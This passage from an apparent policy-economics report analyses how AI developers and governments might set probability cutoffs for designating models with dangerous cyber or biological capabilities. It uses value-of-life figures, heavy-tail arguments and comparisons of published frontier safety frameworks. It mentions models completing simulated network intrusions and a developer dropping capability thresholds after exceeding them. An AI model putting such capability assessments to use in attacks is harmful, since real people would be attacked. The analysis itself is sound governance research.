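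For many models, the exact value placed on a life doesn't change the decision to designate. If a model has a 30% chance of having the capability, designation is worthwhile if each death counts for more than about $333,000. If the chance is 1%, each death has to count for more than $10 million, so the choice of value starts to matter.

### Where the method strains

The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks. Someone who pays $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death could not pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, and probably wouldn't accept $14.2 million in return for it. The method therefore suits harms that expose each person to a small risk beforehand. In a country of 340 million people, 10,000 expected deaths is a risk of about 1 in 34,000 per person. For a pandemic that killed 100 million people, multiplying the deaths by $14.2 million gives $1,420 trillion, which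 is more than ten times what the world produces in a year and more than any society could pay.

The value also rises with income, because richer people can pay more to avoid the same risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) put it at $9.1 million for 2012. The 56% increase over the next 13 years came entirely from inflation and real income growth, not from any change in how bad death is. The same logic gives lower values in poorer countries, which matters when the victims live abroad.

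Multiplying deaths by a price also leaves out disorder. *Biosecurity and AI Risks and Opportunities* describes an engineered respiratory virus so severe that people might be afraid to leave home and essential workers might stay away, conceivably leading to a breakdown of civilisation. Even much milder disruption could cost more than the value assigned to the deaths. If fear of an attack cut output by 1% for a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, the loss would be $300 billion, more than twice the value assigned to the 10,000 deaths. An analyst can add this loss to H, but has to estimate it separately.

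### Are 10,000 deaths at once worse than 10,000 separate deaths?

With a fixed price per death, one attack that kills 10,000 people is as bad as 10,000 accidents that each kill one person. Catastrophe aversion is the view that the single attack is worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that N deaths cost society at least N times as much as one death, and compares this to insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay in more than they get back. Under catastrophe aversion, a 1% chance of a million deaths is worse than 10,000 certain deaths, although the expected number is the same.

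The argument against spending more to prevent a death in a disaster is that each victim loses as much in a road accident. If a government spends up to $28.4 million to prevent an expected death in a disaster but only $14.2 million to prevent one on the roads, it could save more people by moving money from disasters to roads.

Part of the disagreement is about which other losses H includes. A mass-casualty attack overwhelms hospitals and can destroy the communities that would have looked after the survivors. If H already includes those losses, an extra weight on each death would count them twice. The remaining question is whether losing many people together is worse in itself, which can't be determined from wage data.

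Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills exactly 50, this is 0.01 expected deaths a year, worth $142,000 at the American figure. HSE also limits the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year. A site that exposed 1,000 neighbours to unrelated risks of 1 in 20,000 each would stay within that individual limit, even though it would cause 0.05 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the 50-death accident.

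HSE based the 50-death criterion on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, which ministers judged barely tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion may not be valid for burst dams or crowd crushes, so it would be a poor number to copy for AI. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, repeats advice that decisions on whether a precaution costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people who might die at once.

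Even a strong aversion to catastrophe changes the cutoff only moderately. Counting each of the 10,000 deaths three times lowers it from 0.7% to 0.23%. Uncertainty about how many people would die can easily change it by more.

### An estimate for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to value because most of the measured harm is already financial. Anterola and colleagues published a calculation in July 2026 for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiply three numbers:

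expected harm = attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success

For ransomware attacks that seize control of a large company's network, the baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, or $100 billion in all. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to the model would add 10% more attempts and that 60% of the new ones would succeed, adding 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion, of harm. The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack, starting from $500 billion of harm a year without AI, gives $67.9 billion of added harm.

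| Kind of attack | Harm per year without AI | Added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, email fraud, common malware, ransomware against smaller firms | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, software suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |

The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues cut the added harm in the top row by 25%, 50% and 75%, which lowers the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion, respectively.

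H should be based on the roughly $18 billion of annual harm that comes from the ability to break into company networks, not the full $67.9 billion. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack used to test for this ability would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, because phishing doesn't require that ability. If safeguards stopped nearly all of the break-ins at a cost of $1 billion over the year, H would be $17 billion and the cutoff about 5.6%. If the safeguards also stopped most of the phishing, they would be worth applying to models without the capability too, and the developer wouldn't need a designation to justify them.

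Most of the inputs are the authors' own guesses, as they acknowledge. They chose the number of attacks, the success rates and the harm per success so that the ten baseline figures add up to $500 billion. They also chose how many attacks AI would add and how well each form of restricted access would work. They estimate, for example, that limiting the model to vetted customers would cut the added harm to $0.32 billion, but cite no measurements of how well vetting works.

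The 60% success rate has better support, because Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but real companies have defenders. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. That figure would reduce the estimated harm of break-ins at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion and raise the cutoff from 5.6% to about 40%.

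Other choices make the estimate too low. The calculation counts only new attacks and leaves out any improvement in those that would have happened anyway. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion in harm. The figure for hardened targets also looks dated since Astra's results in September. If the added attacks on hardened targets, suppliers and infrastructure succeeded as often as existing ones, they would cause about $3.6 billion in harm instead of $0.25 billion.

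Anterola and colleagues therefore make a strong claim only about public access, which adds well over $1 billion a year whether the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion. That is a good reason for some safeguards, but it doesn't determine where the cutoff should be.

### Why biological harm is harder to estimate

Anterola and colleagues offer no equivalent number for biological weapons. Cybercrime produces victim surveys, breach reports and insurance claims that can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no data on how often people attempt them, how often the attacks succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. Biological evaluations are also weaker. None combines coverage of a whole attack, independent validation and room for models to score higher.

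Researchers can still produce an estimate from judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies together the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would try, their chance of causing an epidemic and the likely deaths. Righetti supposes that AI makes 10% more science graduates able to produce a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers with planning. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year.

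Righetti values those deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The total would be $170 billion at $14.2 million each. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of deaths. Righetti's central estimate with AI is 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate was 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

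### Heavy tails and the dismal theorem

The decision rule uses the average of the possible harms, which can be far above the median estimate when the range is this wide. If Righetti's uncertainty roughly follows a lognormal curve, a standard shape for quantities that might be several times larger or smaller than expected, the average is about four times the median. That is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, most of it due to a few very bad possibilities.

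A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Suppose an attack has a 1-in-100 chance of killing 10,000 people, a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million. Each case adds 100 expected deaths, so an analyst who ignored the million-death case as too remote would miss a third of the total.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that expected losses can even be unbounded, a result known as the dismal theorem. Write y for the logarithm of future consumption divided by today's, so that a large negative y is a disaster. In the simplest case, y follows a normal curve, on which disasters are extremely rare. But nobody knows how wide the curve is, and they have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing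 for all the widths that fit the data produces a curve with heavier tails, on which the probability of an extreme y shrinks only in proportion to

1 / |y|^(n + k)

where k reflects what people knew before they saw the data.

An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable as people get poorer. In Weitzman's model, its value is proportional to e^(−ηy), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption. As y becomes more negative, this value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, however large n is. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, and a society that followed the calculation literally would give up almost anything for slight protection against the worst outcomes. If H were infinite, the cutoff would be zero, and every model with any chance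 of having the capability would need safeguards.

Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If people would give up about 1% of their consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of collapse, the floor is 1% of today's consumption. If they would give up about 10%, the floor is 0.1%. The result depends heavily on a valuation that nobody knows how to make, and Weitzman warns that ordinary values of a statistical life may be much too small for this purpose.

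Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem holds only if the tail is very heavy and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy humanity. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20 or far smaller, but no society behaves this way. If extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues similarly trace the problem to the mathematical form of the preferences and identify the forms that avoid it.

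Weitzman anticipated part of this reply. Replacing infinity with a large finite number makes the calculation possible, but the answer still depends on how large the number is.

Nordhaus also points out that a terrible risk may have no effect on a decision. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should not affect how much is spent on stopping smaller ones. Likewise, a possible catastrophe that safeguards could not prevent adds nothing to H.

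The dismal theorem requires heavy tails, and whether real risks have tails that heavy is partly an empirical question. Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption did not. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2022) examined estimates of the harm from carbon emissions. Two of three standard climate models did not support the theorem, the third did when it gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present, and previously published estimates gave it qualified support. There is no comparable record of AI disasters. The expected number of deaths must be finite because the number of people alive is, but rare outcomes may still account for most of it. A committee that calculates H from the most likely attack will probably set its cutoff too high.

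### Limits instead of prices

Some people object to pricing deaths at all. HSE notes the view that certain hazards are morally unacceptable whatever their benefits. It also objects that comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A sufficiently profitable activity could justify any number of deaths. In AI, developers' revenue could be used to justify deaths in this way, particularly if the people who profit are not the people at risk.

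Another worry is that a committee that sees "$141 billion" may forget how much guesswork is behind it. Ziosi and colleagues note that risks don't have to be expressed as a single value, and warn against settling too early on simplified scores. Anterola and colleagues prefer to count biological harm in casualties, which avoids one disputed conversion, from deaths to dollars.

The main alternative to a price is a limit. HSE treats risks above its limits as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. Below them, it weighs costs against benefits and may require a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant more than three times the benefit, this rule would change the cutoff about as much as tripling H. HSE also recognises that limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases and spend heavily for little gain.

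For AI, a casualty limit might require designation whenever leaving a model undesignated would cause more than 10 expected deaths. If the capability would cause 10,000 deaths, the cutoff probability is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. Applying this rule doesn't require putting a price on a life, but the rule implies one, which is about $100 million per expected death averted at the cutoff if L is $1 billion.

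A casualty limit can also be too lax when safeguards are cheap. Suppose safeguards would cost $40 million if they proved unnecessary, and the model has a 0.05% chance of having the capability. Designation would avert 5 expected deaths at about $8 million each, which is worthwhile at $14.2 million a life, but the casualty limit would allow the developer not to designate the capability. Designating it if either the cost-benefit rule or the casualty limit requires it would fix this while keeping an upper limit on risk.

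### What a tenfold error does

Given all this uncertainty, an estimate of H could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With L fixed at $1 billion and the developer's shares unchanged, the cutoffs are:

| H | Society's cutoff | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 4.8% | 56% |
| $200 billion | 0.5% | 11% |
| $2 trillion | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Underestimating H can be worse than overestimating it by the same factor. In the earlier test-score example, where the true H is $200 billion, a committee that believed H was $2 trillion would designate too many models and raise the expected loss per model from $0.69 billion to $0.87 billion. A committee that believed H was $20 billion would miss more of the dangerous models and raise the loss to $1.68 billion. When the evidence doesn't favour either estimate, using the higher one is safer.

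In every row of the table, the developer's cutoff odds are still 25 times society's. The gap is wider if the developer's losses are capped. With a cap of $4 billion, raising H from $200 billion to $2 trillion leaves the developer's cutoff at 11% but lowers society's to 0.05%, so the ratio of their odds grows from 25 to 250.

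## What cost ratios do published thresholds imply?

Because estimates of H are so uncertain, it may be more useful to work backwards, and infer from a developer's decisions how it weighs the two errors. Suppose a developer thinks that a model has probability x of having a dangerous capability, and designates it. If the developer is minimising its own expected losses, x × αH must be at least (1 − x) × βL. Dividing both sides by x × βL gives

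αH / βL ≥ (1 − x) / x

The left side is the developer's own harm-to-loss ratio, meaning what it would lose from a missed capability divided by what it would lose from over-designation. If the developer instead declines to designate a model that it thinks has probability y of having the capability, the inequality reverses:

αH / βL ≤ (1 − y) / y

Designating at 10% therefore implies a ratio of at least 9, while declining implies a ratio of at most 9. The developer in the running example has a ratio of 8 ($4 billion divided by $0.5 billion), so it would decline at 10% and designate at 12%.

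One decision gives only one bound on the cost ratio. A developer that designates one model at 20% and declines to designate another at 5% has a ratio between 4 and 19, if the stakes are similar in both cases. Designating at 5% in biology while declining at 20% in cybersecurity isn't necessarily inconsistent, because restrictions on cybersecurity work may lose the developer more business.

A stated rule would tell us more about the cost ratio than a decision would. For example, a rule requiring 95% confidence that a capability is absent would set the cutoff at a 5% probability that it is present, which corresponds to a cost ratio of exactly 19.

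### The developer's ratio and society's

Society's ratio, H/L, is β/α times the developer's. With the shares in the running example, β/α is 25.

| Probability the developer assigned | Developer's ratio | Society's ratio, if β/α is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2,475 |
| 5% | 19 | 475 |
| 10% | 9 | 225 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 58 |
| 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.8 |

The ratios are minimums if the developer designated the model and maximums if it declined.

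A developer may decline to designate a capability that it thinks has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it bears 2% of the harm from a missed capability and half the loss from an over-designation, it could believe that a miss is 200 times as bad for the world as an over-designation and still decline. If it bore equal shares of the harm and the loss, declining would imply that it believed a miss was at most nine times as bad.

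A high ratio is also hard to interpret, because the developer may expect enormous harm, care about strangers, or gain from restricting access. In the earlier example, a developer that made an extra $0.3 billion from restricting access had a cutoff of 4.4%. An outsider who knew the cutoff but not the extra profit would infer a ratio of 21.5, although the true ratio was 8.

An outsider can infer a cost ratio from a designation only if they know what probability the developer had in mind. The 2025 designations of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, for example, did not include a probability. Designating at 5% would imply a cost ratio of at least 19, compared with at least 1.5 at 40%.

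Another evaluator's probability estimate can't replace the developer's own, because the implied ratio depends on what the developer believed. In November 2026, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Suppose METR meant a 30% chance. If Anthropic also believed 30% and still treated the models as below the threshold, its ratio was at most 2.3, but if it believed 2%, its ratio could have been as high as 49.

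### Deaths and dollars in definitions of severe harm

Developers and lawmakers have published definitions of the harm they most want to prevent, and some include thresholds for both deaths and economic damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, and harms at these two thresholds are equally bad, each casualty is equivalent to $100 million in economic damage.

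California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ratio of these two thresholds is $20 million per casualty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a third pair of numbers from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value |
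|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million per casualty |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | About $20 million per casualty |
| xAI's 2025 framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | About $10 million per death |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a pair of figures close to xAI's: 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The state has since amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

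The American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, falls between the last two rows. The first two rows count injuries as well as deaths, so they imply a higher value for a death alone. Suppose that 10 of California's 50 casualties are deaths and the other 40 are injuries, each a quarter as bad as a death. The 50 casualties are then as bad as 20 deaths, so the implied value of a death is $1 billion divided by 20, or $50 million.

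OpenAI's wording also allows very different values per casualty. If "thousands" meant 9,000 people and "hundreds of billions" meant $200 billion, the value would be $22 million per casualty. If they meant 2,000 people and $900 billion, it would be $450 million.

A more basic objection is that items in a list joined by "or" need not be equally bad. A school might send a child home for a fever above 38°C or for vomiting twice because it considers each serious enough, not because it considers them equally serious. Similarly, California's lawmakers may have thought that 50 deaths were much worse than $1 billion in damage, and that both belonged in the law.

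The structure of these definitions supports the objection. An incident that killed 40 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither half of California's definition. If lawmakers valued each casualty at $20 million, they would add $800 million for the deaths to the damage and get $1.7 billion, well over the limit.

OpenAI also uses two definitions of catastrophic risk. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident, and notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. If both definitions were prices, OpenAI would value a casualty at $100 million under the Preparedness Framework and a death at $20 million under the Frontier Governance Framework. It's more likely that OpenAI took the Frontier Governance Framework's figures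 from the law and, as it says, set the Preparedness Framework's thresholds so high to keep attention on the very worst risks.

H can't be calculated from these definitions either, because they leave out how likely the harm is. Suppose a missed capability has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the bottom of OpenAI's range, and that safeguards costing $1 billion would prevent it. Designating a dangerous model then averts $20 billion of damage on average, so H is $19 billion and society's cutoff is 5%. At the bottom of California's range, $1 billion, the same 10% chance means average damage of only $100 million, so the safeguards would cost more than they saved even on a model known to be dangerous. If they cost $40 million, H would be $60 million and the cutoff 40%. A capability that can do $1 billion of damage can probably do much more, so these cutoffs apply to the mildest case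 each definition covers.

### How much risk do the frameworks accept?

A developer could turn a definition of severe harm into a limit on risk by adding the highest probability of that harm it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no such limit in the frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025. Its scores run from 0%, for a subject that a framework doesn't mention, to 100%. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13% on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

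Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams run at scale. It doesn't say what probability of those outcomes it would accept, though it hopes its work will encourage others to quantify risks and benefits. xAI gives the numbers in the table above for misuse, but doesn't say how much risk of losing control of a model it would tolerate. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm", and declines to set criteria for acceptable risk from models that pursue goals of their own.

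A low score doesn't show that a company takes more risk than its rivals, because the assessors rated only the published frameworks and a company may have unpublished numbers. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It says it allows "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but it doesn't publish the margins.

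Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in computing power, between the models it tested and the danger level. According to the change notes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced this in October 2024 with a requirement to show that models were "sufficiently far" from its thresholds, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason, but the change left outsiders without a number to check.

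A developer can also change the threshold itself. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's levels for cybersecurity. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version a month later. So when a model isn't designated as dangerous, outsiders can't be sure that its developer has a high cutoff, because the developer may have changed the threshold instead.

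### Borrowing a limit from other industries

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of older industries use three main methods to decide how much risk is acceptable. They look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copy limits from other industries, or compare costs with benefits. The first method resembles using the formula to infer a cost ratio from a threshold, and it has the same weakness, since drivers may not know the risk they are taking.

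The most common method is to copy existing limits, but these vary by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the highest acceptable probability ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year.

Such a limit implies a cutoff. Suppose a missed capability would create a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which safeguards would prevent. If the probability that the model has the capability is p, the annual chance of the attack without safeguards is p × 1%. To keep that below one in a million, the developer must designate whenever p is above 0.01%, which implies a ratio of about 10,000. Under the strictest limit, the cutoff would be one in a billion, and no test could show that a new frontier model falls below either cutoff.

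Comparing costs with benefits gives a very different cutoff for the same attack. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths a year is 10 expected deaths a year, valued at $142 million using the American figure. If a year of safeguards cost $40 million, H would be $102 million and the cutoff would be about 28%, which is 2,800 times the cutoff under the more lenient of the two limits. The choice of method can therefore matter far more than the exact value placed on a life.

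A regulator that accepts almost no risk from a tunnel may do so because tunnels are cheap to make safe, which is one reason to be wary of borrowing its limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI may need its own comparison of costs and benefits, because its benefits are unlike those of any other industry. Maritime regulators, for example, looked at aviation to estimate how much benefit should offset one death, and they used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Koessler and colleagues also say that anyone setting a limit has to choose how to balance false negatives against false positives. A published limit would therefore reveal a good deal about the cost ratio behind it.

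Publishing a limit before the test results arrive would make it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest giving each step of the estimate to a different assessor, so that no single person can push the total below the limit. For example, one might judge how likely an attacker is to obtain a pathogen, and another how likely the attacker is to release it.

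### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic has come closest to publishing both a standard for itself and a standard for society. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a table of capability thresholds, with one column for the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and another for what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and in early December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest.

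The policy has four thresholds, three of which show how the columns differ:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
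| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Research new security methods, log all critical development work, and test models' behaviour | Make the same argument for teams backed by leading states, and for the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

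In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation continuously. In the last row, it expects to lead the industry but says it can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Anthropic's plans differ most from its recommendations where the recommended safeguards are hardest to achieve.

This looks like a published gap between private and social standards, and the policy partly supports that reading. Anthropic writes that what matters "from a societal perspective" is the combined risk from all developers, but it declines to commit to the safeguards that would keep that risk low.

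But Anthropic's two columns differ in their safeguards, while the theory predicts a difference in the cutoff. Both columns apply at the same capability thresholds, and neither gives a probability. The table is consistent with Anthropic treating a threshold as reached at a 5% chance that a model has the capability, or only at 95%. A private cutoff could still lead to different safeguards, because each extra safeguard has its own cutoff, and a developer that bears little of the harm may stop at the less expensive ones. The table alone can't show that this is what happened.

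Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but nobody gains by acting alone. Suppose that two developers have equally dangerous models, and that strict safeguards on each would cost society $30 billion. If both developers adopt them, they avert $200 billion of harm. If only one does, most attackers switch to the other model, and the safeguards avert only $20 billion. Even a developer that counted everyone's losses in full would not act alone, because the safeguards would cost society $10 billion more than the harm they averted. It would still recommend that both act, so its policy would have one column for what it will do alone and another for what it recommends that all developers do.

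A selfish developer would write the same policy as a public-spirited one, but the two would act differently once a rival had adopted the safeguards. Adopting them too would avert a further $180 billion in harm at a cost of $30 billion, so the public-spirited developer would do it. A selfish developer that bore 2% of the harm and half the cost would compare $3.6 billion with $15 billion and decide not to adopt them.

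Anthropic has promised to match or exceed its competitors' efforts to contain catastrophic risk, and to delay its own development and deployment until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably capable model can show that this risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when it is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon catch up. Both promises apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. They fit the collective-action explanation better than the selfish one.

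These promises may seldom take effect, though, because Anthropic has to be confident about what its competitors are doing, and it concedes that it will often lack the information. If it thought there was a 60% chance that its rivals had strong safeguards, it would probably not be bound. Under a third promise, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make "a significant effort" to catch up, but would not necessarily delay anything.

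Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company takes its rivals' recklessness as given when it measures the risk it adds, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them, and that OpenAI had a similar clause. Version 3.4 adds some protection by requiring Anthropic to say when its models pose a significant risk, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from everyone else's. When comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate trust that helps choose its directors must both approve.

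Collective action does not fully explain the gap. In its February announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had been able to adopt its existing safeguards at reasonable cost to the company, but that this might not be true at higher levels. Such an increase in cost would be a rise in βL, which the theory predicts. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and a judgment by the research institute RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A company cannot adopt an impossible safeguard, whatever its incentives. Anthropic publishes no costs for either column, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to expense and how much to impossibility.

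Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers a doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company can "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The announcement may imply little about how heavily Anthropic weighs the harm, even though acting on a forecast might suggest a low cutoff. Version 3.4 doesn't require a halt at this threshold unless one of the conditional promises applies, so announcing that it had been met may have had little effect on the company.

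*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Anthropic took the more expensive step of stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Nothing in Anthropic's own column had required this, although the company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Its plan is therefore a poor guide to the most it will do alone. Anthropic also published no probability with the pause from which to calculate a ratio.

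## How does one country's best cutoff differ from the world's?

A government that regulates a developer can count many losses that the developer ignores, such as a hospital's stolen records or a user's lost work. But if it counts only its own people's losses, it repeats the developer's mistake on a larger scale. Its cutoff odds follow the same rule as the developer's:

national cutoff odds = (country's share of L / country's share of H) × (L / H)

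The world's cutoff is 0.5%. Suppose a country is home to most frontier developers and bears 60% of the loss from over-designation. If it also bears 26% of the harm from a missed capability, its cutoff odds are 2.3 times the world's and its cutoff is 1.1%. If it bears only 4% of the harm, its odds are 15 times the world's and its cutoff is 7.0%.

In the test-score example, these cutoffs have the following results:

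| Whose losses count | Probability cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Expected loss to the world per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.5% | 1.5% | $0.69 billion |
| A country with 26% of the harm | 1.1% | 3.9% | $0.78 billion |
| A country with 4% of the harm | 7.0% | 21% | $2.17 billion |
| The developer's | 11.1% | 28.5% | $2.92 billion |

A national regulator that imposed its own cutoff on the developer would remove about 96% of the avoidable loss if the country bore 26% of the harm, but only about a third if it bore 4%.

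### How the value of a life changes the answer

The two harm shares roughly match the United States' share of world output (26%) and of world population (4%). Cybercriminals target places with more money, so America's share of the harm from a cyberattack is probably closer to its share of output. Its share of the harm from deaths depends on how analysts value lives abroad.

Suppose a pandemic kills people at the same rate everywhere, so that 4% of the dead are American. If analysts value every death at $14.2 million, the American value of a statistical life, the United States bears 4% of the harm. If they instead use each country's own value, and these values rise in proportion to income, a death outside the United States counts for about $1.7 million on average, and the United States bears 26% of the harm.

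Counting foreign deaths for less doesn't give the American government any more reason to be careful. Suppose a missed capability would kill about 14,000 people, including about 560 Americans. At $14.2 million per death, the total harm is $200 billion and the American part is $8 billion. If foreign deaths count for less, the total harm falls to about $31 billion, which raises the world's cutoff from 0.5% to 3.1%. The American part is still $8 billion, so the national cutoff stays at 7.0%. The gap narrows because the world's cutoff now gives foreigners less protection.

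Lower values can make sense when a poor country is spending its own money, since its people may need clinics more than expensive safety measures. They are harder to defend when a company in a rich country decides how much risk to impose on people in a poor one.

### Countries without frontier developers

A country without frontier developers loses some useful work when a foreign developer over-designates, but not the developer's profits, and it is still exposed to cyberattacks and pandemics. In the example, the rest of the world bears 40% of the loss from over-designation and either 74% or 96% of the harm, so its best cutoff is 0.27% or 0.21%, respectively. Both are lower than the best cutoff for the world as a whole.

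Some of these countries may want a higher cutoff than this suggests. A country bears more of the loss from over-designation if its companies depend on foreign models or hope to build products on published weights.

These countries also have little power to enforce the cutoff they want. A government can keep an undesignated model out of its own market, but a criminal abroad can still use the model to attack the country's hospitals.

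Even a country with frontier developers may achieve little by being strict on its own, because attackers could switch to a comparable foreign model. H includes only the harm that designation would avert, so it shrinks if they switch. If most attackers would switch and H fell from $200 billion to $20 billion, the world's cutoff for designating the domestic model would rise to 4.8%. The country's own cutoff would rise to 10% if it bears 26% of the harm, or 43% if it bears 4%. Its developers may also lose customers to the foreign rival.

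Switching models can be easy, as it was for Hugging Face's staff when they turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, after the July break-in. Attackers could also switch if another model were good enough for their purposes.

A country with a strict cutoff may still gain time before comparable models spread. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends using the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. If a three-month delay let water companies and hospitals fix their worst weaknesses, designation could prevent a lot of harm even if attackers eventually got a similar model.

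### What carbon dioxide costs America and the world

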